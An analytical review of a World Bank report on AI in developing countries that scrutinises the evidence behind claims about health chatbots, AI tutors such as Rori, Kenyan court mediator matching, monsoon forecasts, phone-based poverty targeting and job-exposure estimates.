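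One problem was that the model had only the health worker's notes. If the worker didn't ask about a symptom, the model couldn't take it into account, and it also lacked information about which diseases were spreading locally. Newer, more capable models may give better advice, but they would have the same gaps unless they could get information directly from the patient or from other data. In a 2026 study in Rwanda, language models used live recordings of consultations instead of written notes, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

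Tools that address patients directly have a somewhat better record in the World Bank report. In a randomized controlled trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who used the PROMPTS message service learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. The overview doesn't give the size of these effects, and its source is a 2024 publication by Jacaranda Health, which runs the service. In Mexico, a chatbot that guides users through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises improved their mental health at low cost, and chatbots that answer questions about vaccines have raised uptake.

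These services may do better because their users had little advice to begin with, whereas the clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria already had training. It is also easier to get someone to visit a clinic than to correct a diagnosis.

Giving a tool a narrow task also helps. In Kenyan drug shops, an app reads photographs of malaria tests so that a subsidy for malaria drugs goes to people who are infected. More customers took the test, and the cost of treatment per infected person fell.

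### How few tools have had a proper test

For a background paper to the report, Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert counted the studies that could guide a health ministry. Sautmann belongs to the report's core team and is also a co-author of the Nigerian study. With the help of GPT-5, they screened more than 280,000 papers in March 2026 and found 9,762 about health interventions that use AI. The World Bank team shows how the number shrinks with each further requirement:

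| Requirement, added to those above | Studies left |
|---|---|
| Health intervention that uses AI | 9,762 |
| Supports frontline staff in contact with patients | 22% |
| Tested with the intended staff and real patients | Under 4% |
| Carried out in a low-resource setting | 57 |
| Measures a causal effect on health, care or costs | 17 |

The chart's title overstates how rarely articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It gives the share as 0.2 percent, or 17 of 9,762, but Sautmann and Weinert arrived at 17 after excluding studies from well-equipped hospitals and studies of tools for specialists, some of which also measure effects. Among the 57 studies that met the other requirements, 30 percent measured a causal effect.

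The absolute number of studies is more worrying than the percentage. There are only seventeen for every disease, every kind of tool and all developing countries, and they are counted whether or not they found a benefit. A ministry that wants to buy a particular tool will therefore seldom find a trial of it in clinics like its own. The World Bank team concludes that many countries will have to limit themselves to a few applications with strong evidence, which is more cautious than Gill's call to seize the lifeline.

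## Low-cost AI tools in schools

The World Bank estimates that 89 percent of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 15 percent of African students reach minimum proficiency in mathematics by the end of middle school. Many of them sit through lessons far above their level, and private tutors are scarce and expensive. In the foreword, Gill gives Rori, an AI tutor that Henkel and colleagues tested in Ghana, as an example of a cheap substitute. He writes that students gained "nearly a full year" of mathematics from it, at a cost that can be as low as $5 each.

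### A mathematics tutor on WhatsApp

Rori is a WhatsApp chatbot from Rising Academies, a school network. Students work through some of its more than 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. They can type answers and questions in everyday language, which language models interpret. A student who struggles with a question gets a hint, then a worked solution.

Gill writes that Rori reaches students "by text message", which is imprecise because Rori uses WhatsApp. Unlike ordinary text messages, WhatsApp needs mobile data and a phone that can run the app. Rori works on cheap phones and slow connections, but students in the trial didn't need their own phones because they borrowed them at school.

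Henkel and colleagues randomly assigned 11 Rising Academies schools, five to use Rori and six to carry on as usual. Students in the five schools used it for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher in the room to fix technical problems. Students in grades 3 to 8 took the same 35-question test of primary school mathematics in February and August 2023. The Rori group improved by 5.13 questions, about three more than the control group's 2.12.

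The Rori group got up to an hour of extra mathematics a week, so some of the gain in the trial may have come from the added practice rather than the AI. Of the 637 students who took the first test, only 477 took the second. The Rori group lost 30 percent of its students and the control group 20 percent, mainly because of irregular attendance. Those who dropped out had lower scores to begin with, so the trial provides the least evidence about low-scoring students, who most need help.

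The result is also less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools but analyzed the scores as if they had assigned each student separately. Students at the same school tend to have similar scores, so 477 students in 11 schools provide less information than 477 students assigned one by one. The team later published a measure of this similarity in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024). A rough correction based on it puts the gain between zero and six questions.

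The $5 is Rori's projected annual cost per student, not what the trial cost. It covers phones, mobile data and fees for the language models, but the paper has no breakdown. It is a marginal cost, so it leaves out the development of Rori. It probably also leaves out the frequent monitoring visits that, according to the AEA RCT Registry, kept the first trial on track.

Rising Academies and the University of Ghana planned a pilot for 2025 to test whether other schools, including government ones, could manage without such close oversight. The registry entry has no results. The pilot was also too small to reliably detect an effect below 0.49 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect found in the first trial. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a full-scale trial in 45 schools, with about 8,100 students, which would be a proper replication.

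### How a test score becomes a year of schooling

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread around the average. In the Rori trial, one standard deviation was about eight questions, so a gain of three questions gives an effect of 0.36. This would move a student in the middle of the group past about 14 of every 100 others, which is a large gain for a school programme. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, notes that effects considered small by older standards are large compared with what most programmes achieve.

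Converting this gain into years of learning requires a baseline for how much a student normally learns in a year. Henkel and colleagues used their control group, whose scores rose by 2.12 questions in about seven months. At that pace, three extra questions would take about ten months, which fits Gill's "nearly a full year".

Chapter 5 of the World Bank report uses a different method, from Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*. They looked at reading tests of adults in five low- and middle-income countries and calculated how much better people scored for each additional year they had spent in school. The answer was 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so one standard deviation equals 4.7 to 6.8 years. Baird and Pane (2019), in *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*, give an example in which 0.13 standard deviations equals only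 0.22 years. Rori's effect therefore has at least four possible translations:

| Benchmark for a normal year | Rori's effect in years |
|---|---|
| Baird and Pane's American example | 0.6 |
| Rori's control group | 0.8 |
| Evans and Yuan, 0.21 standard deviations a year | 1.7 |
| Evans and Yuan, 0.15 standard deviations a year | 2.4 |

Gill's figure is thus more cautious than the one his own team's method would give. But the less students normally learn in a year, the more years any given gain is worth, so a programme can look very effective simply because the schools around it are bad. Evans and Yuan also describe adults' reading, not children's mathematics, and don't present their figures as a strict causal estimate. RAND, Baird and Pane's employer, says in *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) that the metric has "major flaws" and recommends alternatives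 such as changes in percentile rank.

### The other tutoring programmes

The World Bank team's box on AI tutoring combines 17 estimates from six studies. The average effect is 0.12 standard deviations, which the team converts to at least 0.56 years of schooling. This average is a third of Rori's effect.

| Programme | Country | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, mathematics | Ghana | 0.36 |
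| Copilot, English | Nigeria | 0.31 on the study's assessment, 0.21 on a term exam |
| Saga Education, mathematics grades | United States | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| AI tutoring, vocabulary and reading | United States | −0.01 to 0.55 |
| Reading chatbot | China | 0.19 for words, −0.06 for story comprehension |
| GPT Tutor, mathematics | Türkiye | −0.05 |
| GPT Base, mathematics | Türkiye | −0.09 |

The average is hard to interpret because the programmes differ widely. Saga Education, which accounts for six of the 17 estimates, alternates between human tutors and a computer program. The two most encouraging results for poorer countries each come from a single small trial. The team warns that published pilots may overstate the average effect.

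*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports on the Nigerian trial, which tested six weeks of after-school English sessions in which teachers guided students' use of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The effect was 0.31 standard deviations. Under Evans and Yuan's conversion, that equals 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling, the figure BusinessDay reported. The World Bank's own education department produced the study, and two Bank reviewers, San Martin and Sajid (2025), reran the code and reproduced every result.

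In June 2026, Google announced the results of a larger trial, which the box does not include. The trial, described in *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026), tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that asks students questions instead of simply answering theirs. It involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning replaced ordinary teaching, so extra lesson time can't explain the result, though it might explain Rori's. An outside company designed and ran the tests.

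The gain was 0.258 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. But students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimates that a student one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06. It suspects that weaker students gained less because of their reading ability, digital skills and motivation. Poor reading is a serious problem for text-based tutors in a region where most ten-year-olds can't read a simple text. The students also shared tablets or desktop computers, so the trial doesn't show what results they would get on cheap phones.

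### An assistant for teachers

Children who can't read may still benefit from AI if their teacher uses it. TheTeacher.AI, a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, also runs on WhatsApp, which most teachers there already use and which works better than a website on weak networks. Its developers designed it for teachers partly because many students have no device, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023). In 2020, only 8 percent of the country's secondary schools had internet access.

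Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, analyzed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers and principals sent to the chatbot over 17 months. Most were requests for facts or concepts, and another 11 percent concerned lesson plans and tests. The researchers put a sample of the same questions to Google's local search page and compared the results:

| | Chatbot answer | Web search result |
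|---|---|---|
| Data needed to load it | 0.8 kilobytes | 2,499 kilobytes |
| Cost per thousand in 2024 | $0.30 | $2.41 |
| Share rated as containing errors | 10% | 31% |

The chatbot's cost includes computing, which in 2022 made the chatbot far more expensive than web search, at about $31 per thousand answers. Teachers pay only for data, which costs less than a tenth of a cent per thousand answers. Web search results also suited these teachers poorly, since 86 percent came from American sites and only 2 percent from Sierra Leonean ones.

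The World Bank team writes that teachers in Sierra Leone preferred the chatbot partly because they considered it more accurate and relevant. But the ratings of accuracy and relevance came from 25 teachers whom the researchers recruited around the world. Those teachers saw either a chatbot answer or the text of a single search result, while a person searching the web would normally compare several. The evidence from Sierra Leone covers how often teachers used each tool. There, 53 percent of the teachers used the chatbot at least once every 30 days on average, whereas 25 percent of those surveyed used web search for teaching at least monthly. Björkegren sat on the report's academic advisory committee.

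Use was light, at about three questions a month for the median teacher, and the share of teachers active in a given month fell from 70 percent at first to about 25 percent after 17 months. All users had received between one and several hours of training, which included practice in asking questions and a brochure of possible uses. The World Bank team cites a 2024 study that found teachers needed such support even with a familiar app. Björkegren and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the effect of the training is unknown. Of 529 teachers with a known training date, 60 never successfully sent a question after that day.

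None of this measures whether students learned more. For evidence of learning, the World Bank team cites Brazil, where software graded students' essays and gave feedback. Teachers then spent more time discussing structure and argument with their students, whose scores on a college entrance exam improved. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a 2026 draft study from Türkiye with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, suggests that AI can also make teaching worse. One of its researchers, Alp Sungu, told FutureEd that teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results are not good enough.

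### When students learn less

The best-known evidence of harm also comes from Türkiye. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, including Sungu, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty high school classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints and drew on teachers' input. A control group had only books and notes.

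KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent worse on a later test without AI. Those with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more and then did about as well as the control group on the test. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm, but the students learned no more than they would have from their books. The harm from GPT Base looks much smaller when measured against the spread of scores, at 0.09 standard deviations in the World Bank team's chart.

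The World Bank team also cites a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT later did worse than those without it. This is probably because remembering something takes effort, and the chatbot removes that effort.

A 2026 study of Chinese students in grades 7 to 12, by David Strömberg and colleagues, found a similar pattern outside the classroom. In the six months after students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent while their monthly exam results fell by 20 percent. Exam results fell less among students who spent as much time on homework as before. Early adopters later recovered part of the loss, and students who started later had smaller losses. Because the students chose whether to use AI, the study provides weaker evidence than an experiment would.

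Unrestricted access doesn't always do harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. Both groups spent the same time studying.

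Most of the students asked the chatbot to explain things. The few who had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but the advantage was gone a week later. Probably fewer than ten students used it this way, too few to prove much, though the pattern fits the results from China and Türkiye. American college students may also find it easier to ask a chatbot good questions than a struggling twelve-year-old would.

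Giving students hints instead of answers is the safeguard with the clearest support. Choosing problems of the right difficulty for each student also seems to help. The World Bank team cites a 2026 study by Angel Chung and colleagues as showing that students with a chatbot made large gains compared with students without one. According to Contractor and Reyes, however, both groups had an AI tutor, and only the order and difficulty of the problems differed. If they are right, the study supports adapting the exercises to each student but doesn't show that having a chatbot is better than having none.

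Teachers can also shape the tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results on supervised exams among 7,200 students whose instructors could design AI tools for their own courses. A school's safeguards don't protect students who use an ordinary chatbot at home, but teaching them how to use one may help. The World Bank team cites two 2026 studies in which students who learned to ask AI for tutoring instead of answers got better exam scores and passed more often.

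## AI in courts, farm forecasts and government offices

A tool for nurses, teachers or students may have thousands of users, each of whom needs a device, a connection and some training. In chapter 5, the World Bank team calls such uses the front end of government. The back end is office work that citizens rarely see, such as forecasting floods, choosing which tax returns to audit or deciding which clinic gets the next delivery of medicines. Gill wants governments to use predictive AI for this work before they use generative AI at the front end.

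He argues for back-office systems largely on grounds of cost and control. A back-office system usually does one narrow task for a few specialists, who can check its output before anyone acts on it. The data are often already in one place, because tax returns, contracts and court records pass through central offices. Such a system may be expensive to set up but is cheap to run, whereas a front-end tool costs more with every added user. Predictive methods have also had longer to mature than chatbots. In Sierra Leone, a machine learning tool for distributing medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent.

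The World Bank team is less strict in chapter 5 than Gill is in the foreword. It considers two front-end tools, medical imaging and AI tutoring, ready for wide use. Gill himself praises Rori, which uses generative AI directly with students. Gill's advice is therefore more useful as a starting point for a ministry with little money than as a ranking of all uses.

A back office can also make the same mistake about thousands of people before anyone notices. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's software for finding welfare fraud cast false suspicion on over 26,000 people from 2015 to 2019, and people from migrant backgrounds were overrepresented among them. Some victims lost their jobs or went bankrupt, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. The World Bank team warns that countries with weaker institutions may take longer to discover such errors, and that their citizens may have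 fewer ways to contest them.

### What governments buy and what they report

The Bank's procurement analysis shows that governments already spend most of their AI contracts on the back end. GPT-5 classified 6,127,564 public contracts from a European Union database, the Open Contracting Partnership and the World Bank itself. The sample sizes in the chart notes add up to 15,760 contracts for AI, or about one in 390:

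| Country group | Front-end AI contracts | Back-end AI contracts | Back-end share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 36 | 338 | 90% |
| Lower-middle-income | 149 | 1,302 | 90% |
| Upper-middle-income | 146 | 1,190 | 89% |
| High-income | 1,443 | 11,156 | 89% |

Across all income groups, 78.5 percent of the AI systems used predictive or optimization models, and only 7.6 percent used generative AI. High-income countries signed 80 percent of the contracts, so these figures mostly describe them, but the back-end share is almost the same in every group. The evidence on front-end purchases in low-income countries is very limited, with 36 contracts from 15 countries.

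These numbers measure what governments bought, not whether it worked or benefited citizens. One of the categories is surveillance and biometric identification. The numbers also leave out free services, tools that agencies develop with researchers, and teachers' own use of ChatGPT. Any contracts signed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would lower the share of generative AI.

Classification errors could be a bigger problem, because AI contracts are so rare. If GPT-5 wrongly labelled one in 1,000 ordinary contracts as AI, that would add about 6,100 false ones, almost 40 percent of the AI total. The chart notes don't include an error rate.

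The Bank surveyed government authorities in 129 economies. Sixty economies completed at least one part of the survey, and 57 answered the core module for digital ministries and agencies. Other modules covered health, education, tax, public finance, the civil service and procurement. Officials in developing countries named skills and connectivity as the main obstacles at the front end, and data at the back end. This only partly supports Gill's advice. A back-office system can work without internet access in every village, but it needs good records, which many ministries don't have.

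Fewer than half of the economies contacted answered the core module, and those that did may well have better-organized digital agencies than the rest. Officials were also reporting on their own work. Even so, more than half of the agencies surveyed had no mechanism for evaluating how well their AI performs. This undermines the argument that back offices are safer because staff can check the results.

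### Matching mediators to court cases in Kenya

The World Bank team opens chapter 5 with Kenya's courts, which have sent some civil cases to mediators since 2016 to reduce a large backlog. If the parties don't settle within 70 days, the case goes to trial. The Star's *Judiciary pushes mediation to ease case backlog in courts* (2026) reports that the scheme now operates in 120 court registries across all 47 counties. But the AEA RCT Registry's *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases* reports that 58 percent of the cases return to court without a settlement.

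Court officers used to find mediators by phone and track them in spreadsheets, which took up to ten days per case. Now a digital platform called Cadaster assigns more than 10,000 cases a year, most of them within a day, to more than 1,500 mediators.

Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *SMaRT*, describe an algorithm designed to choose the mediators. It predicts how much each one raises the chance of a settlement, using a method that economists developed to measure how much teachers improve students' results. The researchers estimate how often cases of a given type, at a given court and time, end in agreement. They then check whether a mediator's cases settled more often than that. The prediction for a new case is a simple sum:

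probability of settlement = *p* + *μ*

Here *p* is the chance of a settlement with an average mediator, and *μ* is what this particular mediator adds or takes away. A mediator who settled their first two cases may just have been lucky, so the researchers pull each estimate of *μ* towards zero, more strongly for mediators with few cases. They calculate that a mediator one standard deviation above the average adds about 13 percentage points, which would raise a 50 percent chance of settlement to 63 percent.

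Mediators are accredited only for certain courts and types of case, so the best available mediator should not always get the next case. Suppose an excellent mediator can work at courts A and B, while a good one can work only at A. If the next case comes from A, it may be better to give it to the good mediator and keep the excellent one free for B, where the other mediators may be much worse.

To take this into account, the algorithm generates a sample of cases likely to arrive soon and plans for them together with the new one. It looks for the assignment with the highest value of

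expected settlements − *λ* × (sum of squared overloads)

A mediator's overload is the number of cases they have above the preferred limit of three at a time. Because the overload is squared, one mediator with four extra cases counts for more than four mediators with one each. Administrators set *λ*, and a higher value spreads the work more evenly but leads to fewer settlements. A court officer then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

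New mediators have no track record, so one version of the algorithm draws a random value of *μ* from each mediator's plausible range instead of using the best estimate. The range is wide for newcomers, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high value for one, assigns them a case and learns from the outcome.

### How much the matching could achieve

The World Bank team writes that the algorithm should eventually raise the rate of resolved cases by up to 8 percent. This figure comes from a simulation. Farabi and colleagues used records of 30,633 Kenyan cases to set up an artificial court system, and compared several rules for choosing mediators by the share of cases that ended in agreement:

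| Rule | Mediators' quality known exactly | Quality learned from past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Least busy mediator | 46.7% | – |
| Best available mediator | 56.9% | 47.3% |
| Random draw, without planning ahead | – | 48.9% |
| New algorithm, lowest overload penalty | 61.7% | 49.5% |

The 8 percent is the improvement from 56.9 to 61.7 percent in the middle column, where the algorithm is given the exact quality of every mediator. No real court has this information. The improvement also comes with far more overload than occurs under the rule in the second row, which gives each case to the best mediator with room for it.

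In the more realistic right-hand column, the algorithm is less than one percentage point better than a simpler rule that also tries out newcomers. The gain over current practice could be larger, because officers who chose by hand did barely better than if they had taken the mediators in turn. If their results were close to those of the least-busy rule, the algorithm would add about three percentage points, or roughly 300 fewer cases returning to court each year. This would be worthwhile for cheap software, but Gill writes in the foreword that AI might let courts "radically reduce caseloads".

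An earlier experiment gives more reason for caution. The World Bank's *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results*, a set of slides, describes a test that randomly assigned cases to mediators with above-median or below-median records. The better-rated mediators closed cases 15 percent faster but reached agreements at a similar rate to the others, so the records apparently didn't predict settlements as intended. The rating method was simpler than the new one, so the new one may still help. Farabi and colleagues have approval for a year-long randomized trial that should determine whether it does.

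It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to the improvement so far. The World Bank team calls the algorithm newly deployed, but Farabi and colleagues say theirs is still waiting to be added to Cadaster, where the courts were piloting a feature that suggests mediators. According to the World Bank slides, the delay in assigning a mediator had already fallen by about 60 percent after the courts moved their records to a digital platform. The share of cases with data errors fell from 73 to 2 percent between 2021 and 2022. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping proper records.

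Those records also showed that some mediators had many cases while others who qualified had none. A rough calculation suggests that the problem was uneven distribution of cases more than a shortage of mediators. *Court Annexed Mediation*, an undated web page of Kenya's Judiciary, gives the average length of a case as 73 days. At that pace, 10,000 cases a year would leave about 2,000 open at any one time, or fewer than two for each of 1,500 mediators. But the page lists only 661 of 1,292 mediators as active, and the same caseload would bring them to the limit of three each.

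Other courts use AI for clerical work. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to sort each incoming appeal by legal theme in five seconds, a task that took staff 40 minutes. In India, the nonprofit Adalat AI provides software that transcribes court hearings. Such tools relieve overworked staff, but faster filing won't do much to shorten a case that waits years for a hearing.

In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a case in which a judge had consulted ChatGPT for a ruling, and held that AI cannot replace human judgment. Kenya's system stays well within that limit because it suggests a mediator to a court officer, and the parties decide whether to settle.

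### The monsoon forecasts in Telangana

In the foreword to the World Bank report, Gill writes that AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. He is referring to a good experiment, but the forecast was not an AI product in the usual sense, and the $560 figure applies to farmers who cut back on farming.

Farmers in Telangana have to decide what to plant, and how much, before they know when the monsoon will start. An early start means a longer season, which suits cotton and other cash crops. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) found that some farmers expected the rain up to four weeks earlier than others. They randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups: 100 were offered a forecast of the starting date, 50 were offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 got neither.

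The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, about 40 days before the rain. Burlig and colleagues describe a statistical method that uses climate data from the preceding months to identify "tipping points" in the weather system, and they don't present it as AI. The World Bank team doesn't call it AI in chapter 5 either, but discusses the study among examples of AI forecasting. The foreword refers to the forecasts as "AI weather forecasts".

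That year, the institute correctly predicted an average monsoon. This was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the rain earliest and good news for the third who had expected it latest. The two groups reacted in opposite ways, according to the IGC's *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers in India to adapt*:

| | Farmers who had expected early rain | Farmers who had expected late rain |
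|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | +15% |
| Farm output | −27% | +22% |
| Farm profits | Fell | No clear change |

The $560 figure comes from the first group, whose net savings rose by more than that amount per farmer. These farmers spent less on fertilizer, halved their debts and tended to earn money from other businesses. They were probably better off for not having gambled on a long season. But readers could easily take Gill's sentence to mean that the forecasts made farming more profitable, when this group's farm profits fell.

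The effects were smaller across all the farmers who were offered the forecast. Burlig and colleagues report that food consumption per person rose by 7 percent. Their estimate for net savings was positive but imprecise. An index of overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The World Bank team writes that the benefits were more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes, based on a comparison of this 0.06 with 0.11 from a different study. That would still be impressive, since a forecast costs far less than an irrigation scheme.

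Floods in July make the effect on farm profits harder to judge. *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), the previous year's version of the study, found that good news raised profits among farmers unaffected by the floods.

The experiment also covers only one season, in which the forecast was right, so it can't show how much a wrong forecast would cost farmers. When researchers tested the method on the past 50 years, it was correct about 73 percent of the time, according to J-PAL. Farmers who trusted it would have prepared for the wrong date in roughly one year in four.

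AI could still matter a great deal by making good forecasts cheaper. Conventional forecasting needs large computers and many measurements, which poor countries often lack. Training an AI weather model also takes a lot of computing power, but a laptop may be enough to run one, according to the World Bank team. Google's Flood Hub offers free river forecasts in 80 countries, including places without long records from river gauges. The Telangana study shows that farmers act on an accurate forecast from a source they trust. It supports investing in AI forecasts to the extent that they prove equally accurate.

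Tools that advise individual farmers differ in how much data they need. The crop-disease app Nuru needs only a photograph of the plant. In a short essay on farm advice, the World Bank team describes chatbots that need much more, including registers of farmers and land and data on soils. Without these, a chatbot can offer little more than a general bulletin. It may also recommend the wrong dose of pesticide, so the team wants experts to check its answers to risky questions. The team is still enthusiastic about using generative AI at the front line, which fits poorly with Gill's preference for using it in the back office.

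### Choosing whom to audit

Many agencies have to inspect far more people, firms or places than their staff can visit. A model trained on past inspections can help them decide where to look first. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni used audits of Brazilian municipalities to train a model that predicts which local governments have a high risk of corruption. In Ukraine, the monitoring platform DOZORRO uses AI to flag suspicious public tenders for people to examine.

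According to the World Bank team, no one has yet used the Brazilian approach for enforcement. Doing so would change the data the model depends on. If auditors visited only the municipalities with high scores, they would learn nothing new about the others, and corrupt officials there could go unnoticed for years. Auditors could avoid this by continuing to choose some municipalities at random.

A correct prediction is also of little use if nobody can act on it. Satellite systems detect illegal deforestation in the Amazon, but enforcement there remains too weak to make full use of them. In France, by contrast, tax officials used AI to find undeclared swimming pools and other construction in aerial photographs. The programme brought in an extra €40 million in local taxes within two years, more than it cost. France already had a property tax and an administration able to collect it, so officials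 only had to bill the owners.

### Finding poor households in Bangladesh

Governments that want to give cash to the poorest people often have no reliable income records. They usually rely on a proxy-means test, in which staff visit households and estimate how poor each one is from what it owns. This is slow and expensive. Phone records are an attractive alternative because poor and rich people may use their phones differently, and a computer can score everyone at once.

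Emily Aiken and colleagues compared the two methods in Bangladesh in 2025, in a programme run by the government and the charity GiveDirectly for the poorest 21 percent of households. They measured consumption in 5,000 households to find out who was actually poor. They then trained a machine learning model on more than 1,500 features of phone use and applied both methods to 106,000 households. The World Bank team gives these results, to which the last column adds a rough calculation:

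| Method | Share of poor households found | Poor households reached, out of about 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 4,700 |
| Phone records | 32% | 7,100 |
| Survey of assets | 52% | 11,600 |

The phone method missed 68 percent of poor households, and 68 percent of the money would have gone to households that didn't qualify. The figures are equal because the programme had as many places as there were poor households, so each poor household missed left a place for one that didn't qualify. Phone use in Bangladesh was only weakly related to poverty. The researchers also couldn't match 6 percent of households to any phone records. Only 45 percent of households considered the method fair.

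Aiken and colleagues point out that using phone records instead of the survey saves money that could go to the poor. But even if phone data were free, phone records would deliver more to poor households only if the survey used up more than about 38 percent of the budget. A programme that makes small payments to very large numbers of people could exceed that share, because it would have to visit many households for every dollar it gave away.

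The usefulness of AI also depends on the alternative. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo had to distribute cash quickly, without home visits or a complete register of poor households. Its government combined phone records with satellite images and did better than it would have by choosing the poorest areas. When Aiken and other colleagues tried a similar method in Afghanistan, the results were mixed. A government with time to survey its population has less reason to rely on phone records, which leave out people without a phone, who are often among the poorest.

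## Why fewer jobs are at risk in developing countries

A tool that reads X-rays or sorts court appeals can help the people who do this work, or it can take the work away from them. The World Bank team distinguishes between automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation, in which AI helps a person who goes on doing it. It estimates what share of existing jobs generative AI could affect in each way. The last row below adds the two shares together:

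| | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Open to augmentation | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Open to either | 20.7% | 32.9% |

In the foreword, Gill concludes from these figures that developing economies have "more to gain" and "less to fear" from AI than richer ones. They do have less to fear, since the share of their jobs open to automation is less than a third as large. But they have more to gain only in proportion to the jobs at risk, with 3.6 jobs open to augmentation for every one open to automation, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. The share of all jobs that AI could augment is slightly smaller in developing countries.

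Even a small share of jobs in developing countries is a lot of people, because these countries have 80 percent of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. Out of every 1,000 workers worldwide, about 36 are in developing countries and have jobs open to automation, compared with 28 in rich countries. This is a rough calculation, because the Bank's chart averages 137 countries and the Bank doesn't explain whether it gave larger countries more weight.

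The report describes these jobs as "amenable" to automation. The Bank's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), calls them "at risk", which is a stronger claim.

### From task scores to a share of jobs

The estimates use an index of exposure, meaning the degree to which generative AI could do or assist with the tasks of a job. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, developed the index with the Polish research institute NASK and published it in 2025. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a background paper to the World Bank report, combined it with data on who does which job. The calculation has five steps:

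1. The index's developers took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and surveyed 1,640 workers about how far AI could automate such work. A group of international experts then discussed the scores over several rounds.
2. The developers used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for other tasks, according to a summary by Aix-Marseille University. It scored the 3,123 tasks in the international classification of occupations.
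3. For each of the 436 occupations in that classification, they calculated the average score of its tasks and how much the scores vary.
4. They sorted the occupations into six groups: not exposed, minimally exposed, and four "gradients" of exposure. In gradient 4, nearly all tasks have high scores. In gradient 1, the average is lower, but some tasks score much higher than others.
5. For each country, researchers add up the shares of workers whose occupations fall into the four gradients.

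The last step is a simple sum:

exposed share = *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *s* is the share of a country's workers in an occupation, and *x* is 1 if the occupation is exposed and 0 if it isn't. Only *s* differs between countries, so a clerk in Malawi has the same *x* as a clerk in Denmark.

The variation in step 3 helps to separate automation from augmentation. An employer may not need a clerk if AI can do almost all of the clerk's tasks, whereas a school still needs a teacher if AI can plan lessons but can't keep order in the classroom. Gmyrek and colleagues write that gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation, so the Bank's automation figure presumably covers gradients 3 and 4. They also cite American research in which demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks increased, but rose as exposure varied more between tasks.

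Two invented economies show how the same scores can produce very different results. Each occupation has three tasks, scored from 0 (AI can't do it) to 1 (AI can do all of it), and counts as exposed if its average is above 0.3:

| Occupation | Task scores | Average | Group | Workers in agrarian economy | Workers in office economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | Automation | 5% | 30% |
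| Teacher | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.40 | Augmentation | 15% | 20% |
| Driver | 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.25 | Not exposed | 10% | 10% |
| Farm or building worker | 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | Not exposed | 70% | 40% |

AI could automate 5 percent of jobs in the agrarian economy and 30 percent in the office economy. The shares it could augment are much closer, at 15 and 20 percent. The Bank's real figures follow the same pattern for much the same reason. Clerical work is far more common in rich countries, but every country has teachers, nurses and shop managers.

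### How much depends on the cutoff

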